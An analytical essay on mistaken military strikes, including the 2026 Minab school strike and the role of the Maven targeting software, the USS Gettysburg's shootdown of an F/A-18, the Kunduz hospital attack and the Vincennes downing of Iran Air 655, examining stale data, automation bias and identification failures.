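Human Rights Watch (2026) studied about 40 satellite images of the Minab site from the past 25 years. Between February and September 2016, workers built a wall between the school and the rest of the compound, which belonged to the naval forces of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They also opened a street entrance without a guard post. Two watchtowers near the school disappeared that year, and by August 2017 the courtyard was marked as a football pitch. The school may be older than the wall, since ProPublica reports that maps had labelled the building a school since at least 2013. Yuan (2026), reporting for Xinhua on a CNN investigation, describes a December 2025 image of people apparently playing in the yard.

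*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official says the analyst also identified the building as a school. The difference matters for judging the staff who missed the note, because a note about new walls was a reason to check the building again, while a note that it was a school should have taken it off any target list.

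The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that staff reviewed the Minab building several times but nobody updated the database.

28 February was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. When bombs began falling on Tehran, teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. Human Rights Watch places the attack between 10:23 a.m., when a satellite image shows the school intact, and 11:47, when the first video appeared. A UN fact-finding mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes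 in strikes on Minab* (2026). Just Security had earlier reported three strikes, and the Associated Press could not verify the number.

Human Rights Watch found that accurate, guided munitions had struck at least eight structures across the compound, which makes a stray missile very unlikely. The structures included a naval medical clinic that opened in January 2025, so more than one US entry for the compound may have been out of date. The missiles apparently went where planners had sent them, so if nobody meant to hit a school, this was misuse rather than a malfunction.

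The death toll is still uncertain, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports Amnesty International's figures. The Associated Press reports figures from Airwars, a London research group that spent months matching names to victims.

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
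|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, 168 at most | 123 identified |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | At least 156 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports them | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | 182 | 168 |

Airwars' count is the best supported because it is based on named individuals. The Associated Press and CNN disagree on whether the state media's figure of 168 covers all the dead or only the children. Airwars' range is consistent with 168 being the total number of dead.

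### What unnamed officials add

Public evidence shows that the building was a school and that the US almost certainly hit it. The investigative group Bellingcat worked out where a video of a missile diving into the compound was filmed, and weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

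Almost everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous sources. Officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. US and Israeli forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at Central Command (Centcom) used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps them plan and coordinate operations. The Minab site was in Maven under its old classification, and the system included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

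The same officials said that preparing target lists took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. They also said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because Centcom had left the specialists out of its planning.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. They said that the target-development platform showed alerts about information that needed rechecking, and that commanders set these alerts aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the sources told CNN that commanders did so for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Yuan adds that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking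 officers for targets, and that analysts updated missile launchers and aircraft first because these posed the most direct threat. Information on many fixed sites was up to ten years old.

Bloomberg and CNN may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. The staff cuts are better supported. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection until 2025, has described them publicly, and ProPublica reports similar figures from other former personnel.

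The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. Cohen cites members of Congress who say an outside general submitted a first version to Centcom in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described draft clauses in the House and Senate defence bills that would force the report's release. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and there was no sign of them in early December 2026.

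### Old data, software or haste

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in them. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but said that staff often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he could not say what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

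On the available evidence, people made the error and software helped pass it on. The false classification came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Just Security notes that officials thought an AI system was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The complaint about over-reliance on AI could still be right, because staff can rely too much on a program that works as its maker promised if they believe it does more than that.

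The same kind of failure happened without AI in 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. US officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had its location wrong. China did not accept that explanation. According to Just Security, the planners reportedly used an outdated map. The embassy had moved, and George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not show its new location. As at Minab, extra reviews gave little protection because the reviewers consulted records with the same gap.

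A compressed schedule can explain why analysts updated mobile launchers first, since a launcher's position may be useless within hours, but not why a building's entry remained wrong for about a decade. Human Rights Watch reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the campaign had followed months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets. The planners therefore had time to look at a recent image of each fixed site, unless the Minab compound was added to the list very late.

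It is also unclear from CNN's account whether the warning was about the Minab entry in particular or Iranian records in general. If nearly every entry carried the same warning, it didn't help commanders find the dangerous ones, and they could have met the deadline only by ignoring most of the warnings. Approving the Minab entry is much harder to excuse if it was one of a few with a warning.

### The UN mission's finding

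The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, though this does not mean anyone knew it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as using "wilfully" to include recklessness. In the mission's view, the US was aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck without doing enough to verify whether it was.

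In an earlier analysis, Just Security doubted that the known facts could support a war-crimes prosecution, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known about the school. CNN's report of ignored warnings strengthens the case for recklessness, although a warning that data are old is less specific than a warning that a building is a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to verify a target is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was too obvious to excuse easily.

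Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, adds that Iran appears to have breached its legal duty by placing a school so close to a military compound. Such a breach would not release the attacker from the duty to verify. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

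*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, includes a detail that does not fit the other accounts. It says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, someone had recent information about the compound, and the strike did not result only from an old target list.

### Why staff stop checking, and what speed does

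Staff who expect software to flag old data will treat an entry without a flag as current. This is a form of automation bias, which includes missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. A missing flag is useful evidence that an entry is current only if the software checks for old data.

Staff who wrongly believe that their software checks for outdated target information will underestimate how many entries are wrong. To use invented figures, suppose 5 percent of entries are wrong because they are old, and staff believe the software catches nine in ten of them. When it raises no alert about an entry, they will put the chance of error at about 0.5 percent. If the software does not check for age at all, the chance is still 5 percent. On a list of 1,000 targets with no alerts, staff would expect about five wrong entries when there are about 50.

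The belief can last a long time because most entries are never used for a strike, so most errors stay hidden. Each group can also assume that another has checked. An analyst may expect the targeting staff to look at new images, while the targeting staff expect the software to compare them and the commander expects both to have finished. They can all do their assigned tasks conscientiously without anyone looking at the building.

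Faster processing lets more wrong targets through if checking does not speed up too. Suppose a team has time to check 100 entries, 1 percent of all entries are wrong, and a check catches 90 percent of errors. If the team nominates 100 targets, it can check them all, and on average 0.1 wrong targets remain. If software lets it nominate 1,000 targets, about ten will be wrong. The team can still check only 100, which on average include one of the ten, so about 9.1 wrong targets remain. The expected number of mistaken strikes is then 91 times higher, although the list is only ten times longer.

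Even this may understate the effect, because a longer list includes more low-priority targets. Staff keep the records of the most important targets current and leave the rest, so the targets added last tend to have the oldest records. An error in a minor entry that has done no harm for years, because forces planned to strike only a few dozen sites, can kill people when they plan to strike a thousand.

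An error in one entry can also spread when several programs copy it. If the entry describes a whole compound as military, planners can choose several aim points inside it without rechecking what each building is.

### Which fixes would have helped

Connecting the databases would have addressed the clearest failure, since the 2019 note would have appeared beside the official entry. But someone would still have had to resolve the conflict between them. A safer design would block a building's nomination as a target until analysts resolve any disagreement about its function. Analysts would need time to do this during peacetime. Otherwise, commanders facing many blocked entries on the eve of a war would feel pressure to override the rule.

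If CNN's sources are right, the databases already had warnings about outdated information. The Bulgarian outlet Actualno, summarising CNN, adds that a senior officer already had to approve putting a site with outdated information on the strike list. An expiry date that only added another warning would probably have failed too. It would do more if it removed an entry from the list until someone attached a recent image and a named person confirmed what it showed. The permitted age should depend on the target, perhaps hours for a mobile launcher and months for a building. Commanders would lose some early strikes, which matters if the plan depends on surprise, but they could still strike a building after staff had checked it.

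Automated re-review is promising for cases like Minab, where the evidence was public. Some targeting experts propose comparing entries with services such as Google Maps and sending conflicts to a person. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That doesn't show how many errors the feature misses or how many false alarms it raises. An enemy could also label a base as a school on a public map. The feature may make the original problem worse if staff stop checking entries themselves. Commands could test for this by planting outdated entries in exercises and counting how many reach the final target list.

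Mandatory vetting would remove the option of skipping the check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether Centcom did the vetting. The obstacle is a shortage of trained people, which would lead to targets being approved without much checking. If vetting took two hours per building, 1,000 buildings would need 25 people for two full working weeks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

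Civilian-harm teams ask who uses the area around a target. The Pentagon adopted its plan for such teams in 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on the programme, mapping civilian life before attacks and checking lists of protected sites. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut about 90 percent of the programme. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

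Opponents of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The Minab strike weakens the first argument, because existing procedures did not prevent the school from being targeted. But it does not prove that a full team would have stopped the strike. Bloomberg's account does not settle this, and Bryant told the Associated Press that the list of protected sites was already known to be out of date before the cuts. A team would still have had a good chance of finding a school that was on public maps and had had a website or other online presence for years. But refilling the posts will make little difference if commanders keep the specialists out of planning, as Centcom reportedly did before the attack on Minab.

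## Building a shared picture from networked sensors

At Minab, a US analyst reportedly logged the changes around the school in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no data link. Connecting everyone does not fully solve this problem, because a network spreads mistakes as quickly as facts and can lose a fact without anyone noticing. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, although both had the Link 16 data link and a modern form of IFF.

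### Matching tracks

No two radars measure an aircraft's position identically, so the software that correlates tracks has to allow for some disagreement. It treats two tracks as one aircraft if their positions, courses, speeds and heights differ by less than a set limit, called a gate. Widening the gate makes the software less likely to show one aircraft as two, but more likely to merge two aircraft into one.

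In an invented example, two ships' measurements of the same aircraft typically differ by half a nautical mile in each direction, and a gate of 1.5 miles correctly joins about 99 percent of such pairs. If one ship's heading reference is wrong by one degree, an aircraft 100 miles from that ship appears 1.75 miles to one side of its true position. Most comparisons then fail, and the network shows two aircraft where there is one. Widening the gate to 3 miles would rejoin almost all the pairs but quadruple the area in which the software can match a report to the wrong aircraft.

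Delay causes the same trouble, because a jet at 480 knots covers two miles in 15 seconds. Software allows for this by projecting each reported position forward along the aircraft's course, which works until the aircraft turns, as jets do when they line up to land.

A duplicate track can be dangerous because the IFF reply may attach to only one of the two symbols, making a single friendly jet look like a friend with an unidentified companion. Wrongly merging two tracks can hide an attacker, because a missile that follows a returning jet closely enough can take on the jet's friendly label.

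### Attaching identities

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes several ways a friendly jet's identity can reach a cruiser's display. The ship can query the jet in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that followed Mode 4. The jet can also report its position and identity over Link 16. A separate network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), pools radar measurements from ships and radar aircraft. An operator can sometimes also recognise a jet by its radar emissions.

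The system attaches the identity to the track, not to the aircraft. If the radar loses a jet and finds it again two minutes later, the system may open a new track, and operators have to identify the jet again. An identity can also go stale, meaning that the label stays on a track after the evidence for it has expired. This can happen when two aircraft cross and the software continues each track with the wrong aircraft. The network then passes the wrong label to every other unit.

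### When the ship loses the reply

An operator who sees no friendly reply cannot tell from the symbol whether the aircraft did not reply or the ship lost the reply. Silence is weaker evidence of a threat when the ship loses replies. In the invented Patriot example used earlier, one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer and missiles never answer, so a missile is 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to be silent. If the ship's own equipment also loses 30 percent of replies, about 31 percent of friendly aircraft will seem silent, and a missile will be only about three times as likely as a friendly aircraft to seem silent.

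A second route helps only if it can fail separately. Suppose that Link 16 also misses one friendly aircraft in 50. A crew that believes the routes are independent will multiply 50 by 50 and treat silence on both as 2,500-to-1 evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. But if both kinds of message pass through one program that drops them together 30 percent of the time, the true figure is still about three to one.

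Eyer believes that Gettysburg had a fault of this kind. According to the Station HYPO article, IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and electronic-warfare reports were getting stuck in the Aegis software that combines them, and nobody had told the crew about the defects. Eyer relied on unnamed contacts and wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy published its investigation. The Navy has since confirmed a software problem with IFF, but not every detail of this account.

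### A cruiser that hardly knew its strike group

The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to defend shipping against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, which was in charge of the group's air and missile defence, arrived on 18 December, according to Air Force Times. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who noted that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

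The group divided authority over the air between two ships. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, explains that a commander on Truman controlled the fighters while Gettysburg controlled the defensive missiles. They used "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgment unless a superior overrules them.

That arrangement required the cruiser's crew to know what the fighters would do. But members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air defence commander's staff attending the rehearsal for the group's first strike on Yemen. The cruiser had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but they did not include the defensive fighters' plan, the zones in which fighters and missiles would both engage, or the ranges for handing a target from one to the other. Some of those on watch did not understand when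 the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return.

The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to work with other units, including its exchange of tracks and identities, Business Insider reports. Shukla finds an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the watch officer's log for the last week, or about four in a nine-hour watch. In some faults, according to TWZ, the display held old replies or showed no Mode 5 replies. In others, the system failed to match IFF with the tracks from CEC.

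The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed five times in the last five hours. The crew reset it each time without telling their superiors, although under the strike group's standing orders every US ship was expected to have fully working IFF. The admiral's staff therefore did not know how little weight to give the cruiser's identifications.

### The night of the shootdown

The times below are in UTC on 21 December, though it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the crew fired. Most of the times come from Shukla, but the end of the Link 16 outage and the events after the first launch come from Air Force Times.

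| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Defensive fighters take off from Truman with working data links |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons and start back; more Houthi threats approach, and commanders reassign some of the jets to defence |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
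| 21:51 | All strike aircraft have landed; some defensive fighters, refuelling jets and an E-2D radar aircraft remain in the air |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24–23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each |
| About 23:30 | The carrier's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

Link 16 had been back online for more than two hours when the crew fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the missing identities. Its return may even have done harm by leading people to trust the link. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

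Accounts differ on whether the jets were sending their identities over Link 16, though the crew would have seen the same display either way. Eyer had heard that the jet the cruiser shot down was not transmitting. In Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, attributed the fault to the cruiser.

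The cruiser's radar had a gap as well. The crew reduced its coverage as Gettysburg's helicopter was coming in to land, and kept it reduced until shortly before the shots. The E-2D, which could have filled the gap, was having trouble with its own radar. According to Eyer, at least one operator on the cruiser had received a correct IFF reply from the jet before the reduction. On this account, the ship lost that identification along with the track. When the radar found the jet again, operators took it for a missile.

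The watch was changing at about the same time. The new operators did not know that the IFF had malfunctioned, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. People on the cruiser also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The strike aircraft had landed an hour and a half earlier, but two F/A-18s were still returning from refuelling duty. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, an unknown contact approaching the carrier after hours of Houthi attacks was probably another missile.

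Truman's crew recognized the leading jet as about to land. It was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the approach controllers. The second jet followed five miles behind. Gettysburg's crew mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired within about two minutes of detecting them.

Both airmen in the leading jet ejected just before the first missile struck it. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Shukla puts the launches about 40 seconds apart, while WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) gives 92 seconds. The WHRO article adds that the crew was about to fire on a third F/A-18 when someone on the cruiser yelled "abort".

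### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the group had seen a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who follows the fight on the admiral's behalf, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire.

Station HYPO reports that someone on the carrier had already announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or persistently enough for the message to get through. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

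Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard for the second shot, because the cruiser announced its attack by track number. A listener had 40 to 92 seconds to find that number on a display, recognise the jet and speak up. The five minutes of silence after a pilot protested, while the cruiser was targeting a third jet, are much harder to excuse.

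### The Navy's findings

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with the disciplinary sections blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a lack of both cohesion across the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough when something seemed wrong. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) adds that the report faulted sailors for relying too much on technology that had already caused problems.

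Investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available, and wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness", which the control-room team could not help restore. The phrase describes the captain's state of mind at the moment of firing but does not explain how it came about. Earlier decisions explain much of it, and the investigators acknowledged that some of those were beyond the captain's control. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment and training problems.

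The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship on 30 January 2025. Press accounts say the Navy "relieved" Hodges, but the word also describes an ordinary handover, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents the departure as one.

The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. Unless "mechanical" excludes software, this is hard to reconcile with the passages TWZ quotes, which list the cruiser's deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the shootdown and started 15 training initiatives. A captain needs to know how often the repaired software still loses an aircraft's identity, and the amount spent doesn't measure that.

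### Kunduz, where the gunship lost its links

A crew cut off from the network can make a different mistake. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* covers the attack of 3 October 2015, when US forces supporting a partnered Afghan force fired on the center from an AC-130, a large gunship that circles above its target.

The gunship had taken off in a hurry, without the no-strike list that included the Doctors Without Borders hospital. An electronics failure then stopped it from sending video or email to its headquarters at Bagram, according to The Washington Times (2015).

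Afghan troops planned to raid an Afghan intelligence agency compound that they had identified as a Taliban command post. They gave the Americans the correct coordinates, and a controller on the ground passed them to the gunship, according to the investigation report quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016). But the aircraft was evading a missile launch and was at the wrong angle to process the coordinates, so its sensors pointed at an open field, The Washington Times (2016) reports.

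The crew then searched by eye for a building that matched what they had heard about the target. The controller had also referred to it as a prison, according to the Daily Herald's *Afghan hospital said to be misidentified before being bombed* (2015). The crew settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended compound, which also had a T-shaped central building. The controller had never seen the target, so could not tell that the crew was looking at the wrong one.

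A description identifies a building only if few others nearby fit it. If a crew can see 100 compounds besides the right one, and one in 50 of those fits the description, there will be about two wrong matches, and a crew that accepts its first match will be wrong more often than right. The open field was also a warning that either the coordinates or the aircraft's handling of them was wrong. The coordinates were correct, but the crew dropped them and relied on the description.

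A US gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital in Kunduz. US commanders took 17 minutes to act after Doctors Without Borders warned them of the attack, according to Smith (2015), in *Kunduz hospital attack*. Doctors Without Borders states that 14 of the 42 people killed were its staff. JURIST's *US report* (2016) states that Central Command concluded the attack was not a war crime because the people involved did not know they were firing on a medical facility. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter then ordered the military to emphasise what to do when technology breaks down, according to a news item listed in Afghan War News' *Kunduz Hospital Attack*.

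### Compatible pictures

Neville Stanton and colleagues argued in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) that members of a team need compatible but not identical pictures of a situation. In their theory, awareness is spread across people and equipment, and each holds the part its task requires. A cruiser's missile officer does not need to know how much fuel a jet has left, but the officer and the jet's pilot must agree on what the aircraft is, and each must be able to get missing facts from the other in time.

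Endsley has objected that equipment holds data and only people are aware of anything. Her account of teams also limits sharing to the facts that members' tasks have in common, so the two approaches lead to similar practical advice. They differ more in where an investigator using them would look.

The theory fits the Gettysburg shootdown well. Approach controllers on Truman knew that two F/A-18s were still in the air and about to land. Passing that fact to the cruiser's crew could have saved the jet, and the crew did not need the rest of the controllers' display. An investigator who studies only the captain will ask why the captain misread two symbols, while one who follows the theory will also ask why nobody told the cruiser that the jets were about to land. The same question arises about the 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq.

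An identical picture on every display could have made matters worse. If the cruiser's "missile" label had replaced the friendly one everywhere, nobody on Truman would have seen a reason to object. The lawyer could spot the mistake because the group's display still showed friendly tracks.

Kunduz is a harder test of the theory. The Afghan troops knew which building they meant, the controller had its coordinates, and the crew had the only view from above. These differences didn't matter until the crew had to choose a building. Nobody could tell from the conversation that they meant different buildings, because the same description fitted both. The theory is right that the failure came from incompatible pictures, but people can't use it to detect such a mismatch during an operation. To do that, they need to ask a question whose answer would differ if they meant different places. For example,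 the crew could have read back the coordinates of the building in its sights instead of confirming that it matched the description.

Both cases suggest that a common network is not a complete remedy. The Defense.info commentary *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames separate national air pictures for the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait, and promotes the Integrated Battle Command System, which fuses data from any connected sensor into one picture. Better links might well have helped, but the cause was still uncertain when Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* relayed reporting from The Wall Street Journal. Investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes and whether the two sides could communicate.

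Separate national pictures cannot explain the Gettysburg case, where every unit was American. They also do not obviously explain the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The investigation is still under way.

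### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Crews should report the health of IFF and data links as routinely as they report contacts. A ship should report any reset to the units that rely on its identifications, and each watch should tell the next about it. Crews can also test the system by querying an aircraft known to be friendly. If its reply does not appear on the display, something in the chain is faulty, and the crew should give much less weight to silence from other aircraft until the fault is fixed.

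Shukla argues that command by negation suits forces whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF or data links call for tighter control. The Gettysburg case supports this argument, but tighter control takes time. A cruise missile flying at 500 knots and first seen 15 miles away arrives in under two minutes. Commanders therefore need to decide before an attack which ships may still fire without asking permission, and in which directions.

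A second route for confirming an identity must use different equipment from the first. IFF and Link 16 messages that pass through one faulty program count as a single route. A voice call to Truman's approach controllers would have been a separate route, as would a count of aircraft launched and landed. Nobody should accept "all aircraft recovered" without the number still in the air. At Kunduz, if the crew had a working radio link to headquarters, someone there could have checked the no-strike list for the coordinates of the building the crew was aiming at.

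Crews also need to rehearse with their links down. Instructors should sometimes cut a link or freeze old IFF replies on the display without announcing it, because noticing the failure is the hardest part. They can then record how long the crew takes to notice and whom it tells. The same exercise should include the call to stop. The Navy's word for a possible friendly-fire incident is "Bittersweet", and everyone on the circuit, including the lawyer, should practise repeating it until someone answers. Truman's group had little chance to practise anything twice. One of its officials told investigators that in the two-day exercise they had to tick off each item and move on, even when something had not worked.

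## Deciding whether a contact is hostile

The crew of the Gettysburg took about two minutes to decide that two returning jets were missiles. Nobody can weigh every possible explanation in that time, and experienced people rarely try. Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, found that they usually recognised a situation as a familiar type and took the first response that seemed likely to work, which he called a recognition-primed decision. In 1996 George Kaempf, Klein and colleagues analysed decisions by officers on Aegis ships in 14 incidents. The officers made nearly nine in ten of their judgments about what was happening by matching a few features to a familiar pattern.

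In most other cases the officers built a story that connected the clues. Suppose an aircraft takes off from an airfield that civilians and the military share, while gunboats from the same country are fighting a warship. An officer on the ship may conclude that the aircraft is coming to help the boats. That story explains the aircraft's timing and course, and it leads the officer to expect the aircraft to ignore warnings, speed up and descend to attack.

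The officer may then look only for signs of an attack, or give them too much weight, which is confirmation bias. In a more extreme form, the officer may perceive a descent because they expect an attacking aircraft to descend. Navy medical officers who studied the cruiser Vincennes in 1988 called this "scenario fulfilment".

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

The main record of the case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The cruiser Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, when Iranian gunboats fired near its helicopter. The Vincennes and a US frigate approached the boats and opened fire at 06:43 UTC. The cruiser entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

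Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on its regular route to Dubai. At 06:50 a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where officers control the ship's weapons.

The crew had reason to expect an air attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors.

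| Time (UTC) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet, answering IFF in Mode 3 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode 3 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode 2 reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; another calls out that it may be an airliner |
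| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports of a descent begin |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

### A stray reply and a reused number

Only military aircraft answer IFF queries in Mode 2, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode 3. The Airbus had no Mode 2 equipment. Fogarty's team traced the false Mode 2 reading to how the identification supervisor used the IFF indicator.

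The supervisor selected the aircraft as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator kept accepting replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to change that setting by hand. The indicator showed a reply with code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, because the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far. The reading appeared once, or possibly twice. By then the crew was calling the contact an F-14.

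The airliner's track number also changed. The Vincennes first numbered it 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it over the data link as 4131. The software correctly matched the tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered the old number would have read the strike aircraft's speed and height instead of the airliner's.

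Fogarty's team ruled out a crossover because no two aircraft had shared the airliner's track number, 4131. But someone could still have looked up 4474, the number of a distant aircraft, and mistaken its data for the airliner's. One operator did look up 4474 for five seconds, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two members of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, though its recorded speed stayed below 390. The similarity to the distant aircraft's speed may be a coincidence, and the recordings could not show which tracks the captain and the senior air defence officer had selected.

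### The descent that did not happen

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, kept announcing the aircraft's range and height so that officers busy with the boats would not forget it. The reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and was shouting by the end, although the coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb.

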